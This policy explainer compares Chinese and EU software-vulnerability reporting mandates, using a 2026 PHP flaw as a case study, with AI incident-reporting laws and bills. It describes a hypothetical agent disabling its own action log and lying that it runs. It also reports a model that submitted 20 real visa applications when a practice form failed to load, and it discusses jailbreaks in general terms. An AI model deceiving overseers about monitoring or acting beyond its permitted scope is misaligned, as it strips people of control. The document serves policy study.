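# What mandatory software vulnerability reporting teaches about requiring AI developers to report flaws to governments

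## Software vulnerabilities, AI flaws and why governments want reports of them

Mandatory vulnerability reporting laws require software makers to tell a government agency about certain security weaknesses in their products. China has had such a requirement since 2021, and the European Union since September 2026. Lawmakers have begun to apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). California, New York and the European Union have enacted rules requiring AI developers to report some safety incidents, and newer bills would add dangerous capabilities and other failures of AI models. The more closely AI failures resemble software failures, the more lawmakers can learn from the experience with software.

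A software vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a product's security, for instance to read private data or take over a server. An AI flaw is a broader category that includes any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates the system's safety or security policy or has other unwanted effects, whether or not there is an attacker. A chatbot that invents a court case has a flaw, and so does a chatbot that leaks one user's messages to another, but only the leak would normally count as a vulnerability.

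### One vulnerability from discovery to publication

Security researchers and software makers mostly handle vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure. The finder, who may be an outsider or an employee, tells the maker privately. The maker prepares a fix, and the details become public once the fix is ready or a deadline has passed. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) dates the practice back about thirty years. Shared reference systems have developed around it, including the CVE list, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, and a common scale for scoring severity.

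Two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites, went through this process in 2026. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the first signs of one of them appeared in 2024, when a developer fixing a different bug noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at a particular moment. Nobody then knew how to exploit it. The security team drew up several fixes, each with drawbacks elsewhere, and because the team decided by consensus, the work stalled and restarted for months.

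On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif privately reported an attack that let a stranger run code on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and another security firm, Wiz, reported further ways to attack on 24 August. The maintainers then worked privately on a fix for ten weeks. They gave the patch in advance to distributors, companies that package PHP for their own customers, so that those customers could update as soon as the flaw became public.

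The secrecy failed two days before the planned release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had published a video of the attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The PHP Foundation also accuses one distributor, Chainguard, of shipping the fix early, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October.

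A government can enter this sequence before there is a fix. If the maintainers had been required to notify an agency as soon as they learned of the attack, that agency would have had the details for ten weeks while much of the web was vulnerable to it. It could have used the time to protect its own systems or to break into other people's. China's rule applies to software makers at this early stage. Without private notice, an agency has little information to work with. *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), a warning from CERT-EU, the team that defends the EU's own institutions, came out on 20 October and cited PHP's announcement of the coming release and two social-media posts. It gave a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 and advised organisations to prepare to patch, or to consider disconnecting PHP applications from the internet until the fix arrived.

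Once a fix exists, governments mostly help by spreading the warning more widely and giving it more authority. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* that on 21 October the US National Security Agency and the FBI told organisations to update their systems immediately or take them offline. Companies and governments took down hundreds of websites that day.

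Governments can also require a report when a flaw is exploited, and the EU has built its duty around this. The duty covers actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them on a system without the owner's permission. That evidence can be hard to get. The US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed the PHP flaws as exploited on 26 October and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to patch. But Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, notes that CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, and that two security companies had announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims. These reports came after the PHP flaws had been fixed. When attackers find a flaw first, a report triggered by exploitation reaches the agency while the flaw is still open.

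The PHP leaks came from companies inside the trusted circle. Including a government agency in that circle would have added another possible source of leaks, though a single case can't show how much risk it would have added. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage disclosure plan that OpenAI based on the episode. Under the plan, the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, but a reporting law takes part of that decision away from them.

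### Four kinds of AI finding

Proposals for AI reporting often group very different things together. The most familiar is an ordinary security vulnerability in a product that contains AI. In 2023, LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, had one that let an attacker run code on the machine hosting the application. That vulnerability has a CVE number, and software makers know to respond to such a report by repairing the code and publishing a new version.

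A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. For example, a user might find a wording that gets a chatbot to help make a nerve agent after it has declined, without breaking into any computer system. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model was refusing to do, and governments have little reason to concern themselves with one that only gets a model to swear. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026. It treats a safeguard weakness as a security vulnerability only if it belongs to a small, severe minority, such as universal jailbreaks or failures that bear on biological or cyber attacks. For those in public systems, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It classes most other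 problems, from flattery to deception, as "behavioral flaws" and decides case by case whether to give any notice.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to grave harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. In the PHP case, for example, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif found the critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A criminal with the same help would have had a way into many servers and no reason to tell the maintainers. OpenAI wanted the model to be able to find such flaws, so this was not a malfunction.

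Vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and capabilities are properties of a system that can exist for years before anyone notices them, whereas an incident is an event. People who study advanced AI worry most about incidents in which the model itself acts against its controls. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might switch off the log of its own actions while working on its developer's code, then tell the developer that the log is running. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that California's law SB 53 can make such a deception reportable before it has hurt anyone, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires actual harm. By that standard, the switched-off log is a near miss, an event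 that could have become a harmful incident but did not.

A single attack can involve a software vulnerability, a jailbreak and a model's ability to find vulnerabilities. For example, an intruder could jailbreak a model, use it to find an unknown vulnerability in a hospital's software and enter the hospital's network that way. The software maker can then repair the vulnerability and the AI developer can block the jailbreak, but the model will still have the ability to find vulnerabilities.

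### How AI flaws differ from software vulnerabilities

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everybody expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is almost useless to the filter's maker, but a repeatable method for getting past the filter is useful. Some outputs, however, are so unacceptable that a developer counts a single one as a problem. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore want reports to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. Their page summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors that also proposes a standard report form covering the system, the time, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw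 and the policy it violates.

A low success rate offers little protection when users can easily retry a jailbreak. If a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Low rates also make repairs hard to verify. A developer that sees no failures in 100 attempts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. The choice of prompts also affects the measured rate. A finder can pick examples that make a model look worse than it is, and a developer can reject a sound report by claiming that the finder did so. Software can also behave irregularly, as the timing of the PHP memory error shows, but once PHP's developers understood the condition that caused the error, they could write code to handle it.

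People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues define it as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, as set out in the model card, the document in which a developer describes the model. By this definition, the same output can be a flaw in Meta's Llama 2, which has an extensive card, but not in a model from the French company Mistral that other firms are meant to build on and adapt. The definition is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but if it determined what developers were legally required to report, a developer could reduce its obligations by promising less. Cattell and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing an independent panel to hear appeals when a developer rejects a report, and a clause that widens a model's scope as unplanned uses become common.

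Fixes for AI flaws are also less certain. A developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, and a problem solved in one version can return in the next. Some behaviours have no known remedy, and before giving a developer advance notice, Transluce asks whether the issue is an unsolved scientific problem. This is a difficulty for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps quiet for a time because a fix is on its way. The arrangement can still work for AI. Researchers at Google who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI privately and published after the usual 90 days. But if no fix is coming, secrecy protects nobody for long and prevents customers from choosing a safer product.

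AI developers can deliver fixes more easily than PHP's maintainers can, because most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, where a change reaches every user at once. But outsiders often cannot tell which version they are using, and after a change they can no longer reproduce the problem. An agency that receives a report a month late may have nothing left to examine, unless the developer has kept the old version and its records.

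If one general-purpose model has a weakness, similar models often have it too. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Appel attributes this to similar training data or architectures. Software products that share a component can also share its flaws, but one repaired component can serve everyone who uses it. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company has to build and test its own defence, and the first to finish may expose the rest by publishing. Many researchers now tell only one of the affected developers, or nobody. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to every affected company and to government agencies, and set a delay before the public is told. Sharing a report with more recipients before a fix is ready increases the risk of a leak, which is the difficulty PHP had with its distributors.

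Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. Old software also stays in use. One analysis identified some 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 ran versions too old to receive updates, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get the patch. But the owner of an unpatched web server is the likely victim and has every reason to update once someone explains the danger, while a person who keeps an open-weight model because it will help with a weapon wants the flaw, and an advisory will not change that. Transluce therefore reserves the right to withhold dangerous specifics, especially where nobody can patch the system.

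A dangerous capability fits the software pattern worst, because it may be a feature that customers pay for. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to find vulnerabilities would have taken that ability away from Calif. A developer can limit who gets access, train the model to refuse some requests and monitor how people use it, but the capability remains, and a jailbreak may undo the refusals.

### What governments want the reports for

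Governments have two reasons to ask for reports. The first is to speed up defence by getting a warning or a countermeasure to the people at risk before an attacker reaches them. The second is to inform policy by learning how often AI systems fail, in what ways, and whether the existing rules are enough. The table shows how far each kind of finding serves each aim.

| Finding | Faster defence | Knowledge for policy |
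|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability in an AI product | Strong: an agency can warn users and press them to patch, as with PHP | Modest: much like other software data |
| Jailbreak | Strong only for severe ones, especially those that work on several developers' models | Useful in bulk: success rates over time show whether safeguards are improving |
| Dangerous capability | Indirect: no patch to hand out, but likely targets gain time to prepare | Strong: bears on who should have access, and when |
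| Model acting against its controls | Strong if the model is still active or beyond the developer's reach, otherwise weak | Strong: direct evidence of how well developers control their models |

A report helps defence only if its recipient can act on it. An agency that learns of a software vulnerability can tell thousands of system owners to install a fix. Only a handful of AI developers can act on a jailbreak, so the agency is useful mainly as a go-between. That role is difficult even in software. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the US government had oversold Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating the handling of vulnerabilities, though they expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first.

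The PHP case suggests that a report of a dangerous capability can help defenders even though there is nothing to install. The Foundation blames the long delay after 2024 partly on a shortage of people who knew the code well enough. A government that learns early that models can find this class of error has time to pay for such people, at PHP and similar projects, before attackers have equally good models. This defence takes months, so the report has to arrive well before the harm.

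A government that wants to know whether AI failures are becoming more common needs reports that it can compare and add up, and Sidhu and colleagues find too few of these. Researchers and regulators have not settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm from one model used in many separate deployments. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Developers will also miss some failures. In one study of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The problems that outsiders notice now tend either to be reported privately to the developer and go no further, or to appear on social media, so a government that relies on public information sees mainly the failures that someone chose to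 publicize.

The two aims also call for different amounts of detail. To help several companies block a jailbreak, an agency needs the input itself, which an attacker would like to steal. To judge whether safeguards are improving, it needs success rates, dates and model versions, but not the input. A reporting duty meant only to inform policy can therefore require far less dangerous material than one meant for defence, and the reports can usually wait until the developer has done what it can about the flaw.

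## How the Chinese and European software mandates work

China and the European Union both require companies to report vulnerabilities in their own products, and neither requires outside researchers to tell the state about flaws. In China the duty begins when the company learns of the vulnerability, while in the EU it begins only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it.

### China's two-day report

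Three Chinese authorities issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities on 12 July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the work and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises how companies manage vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pursues people who use vulnerabilities to commit crimes.

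China's Cybersecurity Law creates a general duty to report vulnerabilities, and the 2021 rules specify where the report must go and how soon. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) is a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, of the law as amended in October 2025. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a vulnerability in its product or service to act on it immediately, inform users promptly and report to the authorities "in accordance with regulations".

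Under *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), a provider's duty begins when it discovers a vulnerability in its product or is told of one, whether or not anyone has exploited it or a fix exists. The provider must confirm the problem, assess how much damage it could do and organise a repair. Within two days, it must also report the vulnerability to MIIT's online platform for sharing threat information. If the weakness is in another company's component, the provider must tell that supplier. If customers need to install an update or take other precautions, it must warn them and offer technical help. It must also keep a channel open for outside reports and store logs of them for at least six months, which would let an inspector check when the two days began.

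Under Article 7 of the rules, the report must give the product's name, model and version, and the vulnerability's technical characteristics, potential harm and scope. These details give a skilled person a good start on building an attack, though they fall short of a working one. MIIT's platform forwards the information to a notification centre under the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national emergency response team. State-sponsored hackers also receive it, according to an Atlantic Council study described in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*.

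It can be hard to say when a company has "discovered" a vulnerability. Under a rule like China's, a strict regulator could say the duty to report the PHP memory error began in 2024, when a developer first noticed it. PHP's maintainers could reply that they didn't know the bug was a vulnerability until Calif's report in August 2026.

A provider that fails to report will first receive a warning and an order to correct the failure. It faces a fine if it refuses or if the failure has serious consequences. Duan and Xie give the 2021 range as 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $74,000, with a separate fine of up to 100,000 yuan for the manager responsible. These figures predate the 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law. Fines of that size would not trouble a large company, so it probably complies more to stay on good terms with the ministry than to avoid a fine.

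### Whom the two-day duty binds

English-language accounts often describe a wider duty. Schneier (2021) wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, applies the duty to "companies and researchers".

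Article-by-article summaries of the rules do not support this. Duan and Xie list the two-day report only among the obligations of product providers. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* places it in Article 7 and assigns it to vendors, and *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products*, from the Spanish law firm Garrigues, lists it under suppliers' obligations. Researchers appear in Article 6, which uses the verb "encourages" in *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a translation by HackerOne, a company that connects researchers with software makers. Duan and Xie likewise list reports from other organisations and individuals, whether to the provider or to any of four state databases, as encouraged activities.

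Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide that treats the 2021 rules as current law, assigns the two-day reporting duty to "network operators", meaning organisations that run networks or online services. Duan and Xie's table does not list this duty for operators, though it does require them to verify and repair vulnerabilities in their own systems. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law separately requires operators to report incidents. Many large technology companies are both providers and operators, which may explain the mix-up.

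The ministry may not keep to the narrow reading. It suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported a flaw in Log4j, a component that Alibaba did not make. But the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found it unclear whether the ministry based the suspension on the 2021 rules or on a contract.

Even on the narrow reading, most flaws that researchers find can reach the state. A researcher who follows coordinated disclosure tells the maker first, and a maker covered by the rules then has two days to report the flaw to the ministry. The researcher never has to contact the ministry, but can keep the flaw from the ministry only by not telling the maker either.

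### What finders in China may publish

The rules restrict what researchers may publish much more than they require researchers to report. People who look for or collect vulnerabilities may not publish one until the provider has taken steps to fix it. A finder who thinks the public needs to know sooner must assess the case with the provider and report it to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then take charge of publication.

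This removes the finder's main way to pressure a slow company, which is to set a deadline for publishing the details whether or not a fix is ready. In China, a provider can keep a vulnerability secret by doing nothing, unless the two ministries decide otherwise.

Other limits apply even after a fix. A finder who publishes a vulnerability must publish the remedy or precautions at the same time, and must not deliberately exaggerate the danger. The rules forbid publishing details of vulnerabilities in systems that network operators are running. They also forbid publishing programs made specifically for attacks, and it is unclear whether this covers the demonstration code that researchers often release so that defenders can test their own systems. During major national events, finders need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish any vulnerability. Some of these limits resemble good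 practice elsewhere. Transluce, for instance, also withholds dangerous details in some cases, but it makes that decision itself.

Finders also may not give unpublished details to any organisation or person abroad except the product's provider. Schneier reads this as blocking the trade in cyber weapons while leaving researchers free to warn foreign companies, but it also bars them from telling a foreign emergency response team or coordination centre. If China applied the same rule to AI flaws, a Chinese researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on five foreign models could report it to each of the five developers, but not to the kind of shared clearing house that Longpre and Appel propose.

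The penalties for breaking these rules can be heavier than those for failing to report. As of 2021, according to Duan and Xie, authorities could fine an organisation that collects or publishes vulnerabilities up to 100,000 yuan, suspend its business, close its website or revoke its licence. People outside the trade who illegally collected, sold or published vulnerabilities risked up to 15 days in detention and a fine of up to 1 million yuan.

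### What starts the European duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026. That duty covers products already on sale as well as new ones.

The duty falls on manufacturers, including any importer or distributor that sells a product under its own name or substantially modifies it. A product includes any remote computing it needs to work, so if a phone app depends on a service that the same company developed, that service is part of the product. The act excludes websites and cloud services that do not support a product. It therefore probably covers the servers behind an AI company's phone app, but not a chatbot that exists only as a website.

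The manufacturers' duty also doesn't cover software that volunteers give away without earning money from it. The act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide long-term support for free software that businesses rely on. Stewards' reporting duties start in December 2027, apply only to the extent that the stewards are involved in development, and carry no fines. The PHP Foundation would probably count as a steward.

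The first of two things manufacturers have to report is an actively exploited vulnerability. A company that finds a serious weakness in its own code, or hears of one from a researcher, does not have to report it to the authorities for that reason alone. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation but the act does not, so CISA's listing of the PHP flaws would not have started the European duty by itself. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the duty depends on the manufacturer's knowledge of the exploitation, not the age of the vulnerability. A company must report a weakness it has known about for years if it learns today that attackers are using it, but it does not have to report exploitation it already knew of before 11 September 2026.

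The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security. An incident is severe if it harms, or is capable of harming, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it leads, or is capable of leading, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. For example, a company would have to report a break-in to the system it uses to build updates, even if it removed the intruder before any customer received a tampered version. The software law therefore covers some near misses that the EU's AI Act leaves out.

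Article 15 lets anyone voluntarily report other vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses. The authorities must keep these reports confidential, and reporting creates no new obligations for the person reporting. If an outsider reports an actively exploited vulnerability, the national team that receives the report must promptly tell the manufacturer, which then has to consider whether it must report the vulnerability itself. When ENISA updated its guidance in mid-October, its platform could not yet take voluntary reports, and the agency was directing outsiders to the national teams.

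### Three reports, from warning to full description

A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send an early warning. Security experts opposed this deadline in a 2023 open letter. The warning only has to state that a vulnerability is being actively exploited and, if the manufacturer knows, which EU countries the product is available in. For an incident, it also has to state whether the manufacturer suspects a crime or malicious act.

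A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of the same moment. For a vulnerability, it covers the product, the general nature of the weakness and of the attack, the steps the manufacturer has taken and the steps users can take. The manufacturer also indicates how sensitive it considers the information. Because the description only has to be general, a company in PHP's position could report that attackers were running code on servers through a memory error, without including the request that triggers it.

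The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. It describes the vulnerability, its severity and impact, the details of the fix, and anything the manufacturer knows about the attacker. For incidents, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification and must explain the likely cause.

This order keeps the most detailed account of a vulnerability out of government systems until users can protect themselves. But if no remedy ever appears, the final report never comes due. The national team can ask for an interim report, but the act guarantees nothing beyond the 72-hour summary. This gap matters little for software, because makers can usually repair a vulnerability, but it would matter more in a law on AI flaws, some of which have no known remedy.

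Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the flaw and any steps users can take. If a manufacturer is too slow, the national team may tell users itself. The reporting articles do not limit what a finder may publish.

A manufacturer that breaks Article 14 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms pay no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under the act, reporting does not by itself increase a company's liability, though a report can still draw attention to a product. National teams give product regulators the information they need for enforcement, and ENISA can use the reports to propose joint inspections of a whole category of products.

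### One platform, several recipients

The EU had its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, build a single reporting platform because a company selling across the EU might otherwise have to notify authorities in 27 countries within a day. A manufacturer files one report for each vulnerability or incident, and it goes to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA at the same time.

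A manufacturer normally has to report to the CSIRT in the country where it makes most of its decisions about product security or, if that is unclear, where it has the most employees in the EU. A company with no main establishment in the EU reports in the country of the authorised representative who acts for most of its products. If it has no representative, it reports in the country of its main importer or, failing that, its main distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country with the most users. A foreign company with a representative in Ireland would report to the Irish CSIRT, even if most of its customers were in Germany. A company that reports to the wrong CSIRT may have to file again.

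According to ENISA, staff use personal EU accounts with two-step login. One person acts as the manufacturer's main representative and can invite up to 20 others. The CSIRT checks that these people represent the company, but an unverified representative can send up to 20 reports in the meantime, so the check does not delay urgent warnings. Companies cannot connect their own systems to the platform and have to fill in its forms by hand. If the platform is down, they file once it returns, though they may contact the CSIRT directly if the matter is urgent.

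The first CSIRT must then pass the report, without delay, to the CSIRTs of every other country where the manufacturer has indicated that the product is available. A report on a widely sold product therefore reaches 27 national teams and ENISA. ENISA may also pass information to the EU's network for managing large cyber crises, and the Commission and member states may exchange sensitive information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. After a fix is out, ENISA adds the vulnerability to a public European database, in agreement with the manufacturer. Every two years it must also write a report on trends, so the information manufacturers submit is used for policy as well as defence.

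### When a national team may hold a report back

Each new recipient can warn people in its own country, but is also another place from which the details could leak. The act lets the first CSIRT delay onward sharing in exceptional circumstances, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) defines those circumstances. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, but the CSIRT decides whether to grant it.

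A CSIRT can delay sharing a report because of its contents only if it passes a general test. The security risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and ordinary handling rules must not be enough to control that risk. Those rules include the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share information. One of the first four reasons in the table must also apply. The last two reasons concern the security of the recipients and the platform, and do not depend on the general test.

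| Reason for delay | When the delay ends |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects to offer a fix or other protection within 72 hours | After 72 hours at the latest, even if the protection has not arrived |
| The report contains enough to build an attack | When effective protection is available |
| A partial version gives the other CSIRTs enough to protect their countries | When effective protection is available; the CSIRT then shares the full report |
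| The CSIRT is acting as a trusted go-between in a coordinated disclosure | When delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent |
| Another CSIRT has suffered a security incident or cannot keep the report confidential | When that CSIRT has restored its security or shown that it has corrected the problem; the others need not wait |
| A security incident has put the confidentiality of the platform in doubt | When ENISA announces that it has restored the platform's security |

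The second reason is the most important for serious flaws. The Commission describes it as rare and gives the example of a vulnerable version that differs only slightly from an earlier, safe one. Comparing the two reveals the weakness, so even an unskilled attacker might need no further research. A delay for this reason has no fixed time limit, but it may last only as long as strictly necessary, and advice to users can count as protection. If the EU used the same test for jailbreaks, the exception that the Commission considers rare could become the normal case, because the input itself is often the whole attack.

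During an ordinary delay, ENISA still receives the report but other national teams do not. The CSIRT must tell ENISA at once that it is withholding the report, why, and when it expects to share it. A separate provision, for "particularly exceptional circumstances", allows the CSIRT to withhold the details of the 72-hour notification from ENISA too. It applies if the manufacturer indicates that attackers are known to have used the vulnerability only in the first CSIRT's country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack, and that the manufacturer has cited security grounds. If ENISA sees a danger to the whole EU market, it must recommend that the CSIRT release the full report, but it cannot order the CSIRT to do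 so.

These provisions leave much to the judgement of each national team. A cautious CSIRT could often delay passing on reports and leave other countries exposed, while a less careful one could send details to many recipients weeks before a fix. The Commission must report by 11 September 2028 on how the delays have affected the platform.

### The two designs compared

| | China | European Union |
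|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of hardware and software | Manufacturers; open-source stewards from December 2027 |
| Trigger | Learning of a vulnerability in one's own product | Learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident |
| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix, or one month after the 72-hour report for incidents |
| Contents | Product and version, technical characteristics, harm and reach | Brief warning, then general information; full description after a fix |
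| First recipient | MIIT | One national CSIRT, and ENISA at the same time |
| Onward sharing | Police notification centre and CNCERT | CSIRTs wherever the product is available, with limited grounds for delay |
| Outside finders | Encouraged to report | May report voluntarily |
| Publication | No publication before a fix without the ministries; no unpublished details to anyone abroad except the provider | No limit on finders in the reporting articles; manufacturers must inform affected users |
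| Maximum fine for not reporting | 500,000 yuan in 2021 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

China requires reports of vulnerabilities before there is a fix, whether or not anyone has exploited them, while the EU requires reports of those that attackers have already exploited. If PHP's maintainers had been under China's rule, they would have had to report the flaw to MIIT by 13 August 2026, two days after Calif described its attack and more than nine weeks before the fix came out. The EU's rule would not have required a report in that period, because nobody had reliable evidence of an attack. If a criminal had broken into a server this way in September and the maintainers had found out, the EU's rule for manufacturers would have given them 24 hours to warn a CSIRT and ENISA. With the fix still weeks away, the CSIRT could have withheld the details from other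 countries under the second ground in the Commission's list.

A thief who broke into the Chinese database could therefore find vulnerabilities that no attacker yet knew about. Those stolen from the European platform would already be known to at least one attacker, but spreading them further could still do great damage if they were easy to exploit and had no fix. The European approach lowers the risk from theft, but it also means that agencies don't learn from mandatory reports about vulnerabilities that defenders find first, however dangerous they are.

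## What AI developers must report now and what the bills would add

AI developers already have to report some failures of their models to California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will add similar duties at the start of 2027. These laws mostly require a report only after an incident, usually one that has done serious harm. Congress is considering bills that would create a federal reporting duty. One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also cover dangerous capabilities and near misses.

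### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It binds frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report "critical safety incidents", and the law lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
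- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

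Only the last of these can apply before harm occurs, and it requires deception, so it may not cover an agent that breaks out of its test environment without misleading anyone.

California law gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the law's disclosure rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

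New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that both use essentially California's definition of a reportable event, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline will therefore speed up reports of events that have rarely, if ever, happened. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

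California does get some information about dangerous capabilities from the largest developers. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A developer that discovers an alarming capability the day after sending a summary can usually wait until the next one to report it.

### The EU AI Act

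Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

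- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. It is unclear, for example, whether copying a company's private data counts as serious harm to its property.

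Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. The code sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

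The act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include them, but only in non-binding guidance. A developer that disagreed could argue that it had no duty to report a break-in that caused none of the harms the definition lists.

The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for these models until 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

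### What the White House has demanded

No federal law generally requires American developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella list older laws that apply when such behaviour has particular consequences. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. If a developer sees alarming behaviour in a test, but no data leaks and investors and consumers are unaffected, it may have no clear duty to disclose what it saw.

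The White House tried to fill this gap in October 2026, when President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force was responding to a case that Anthropic had disclosed, which is described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

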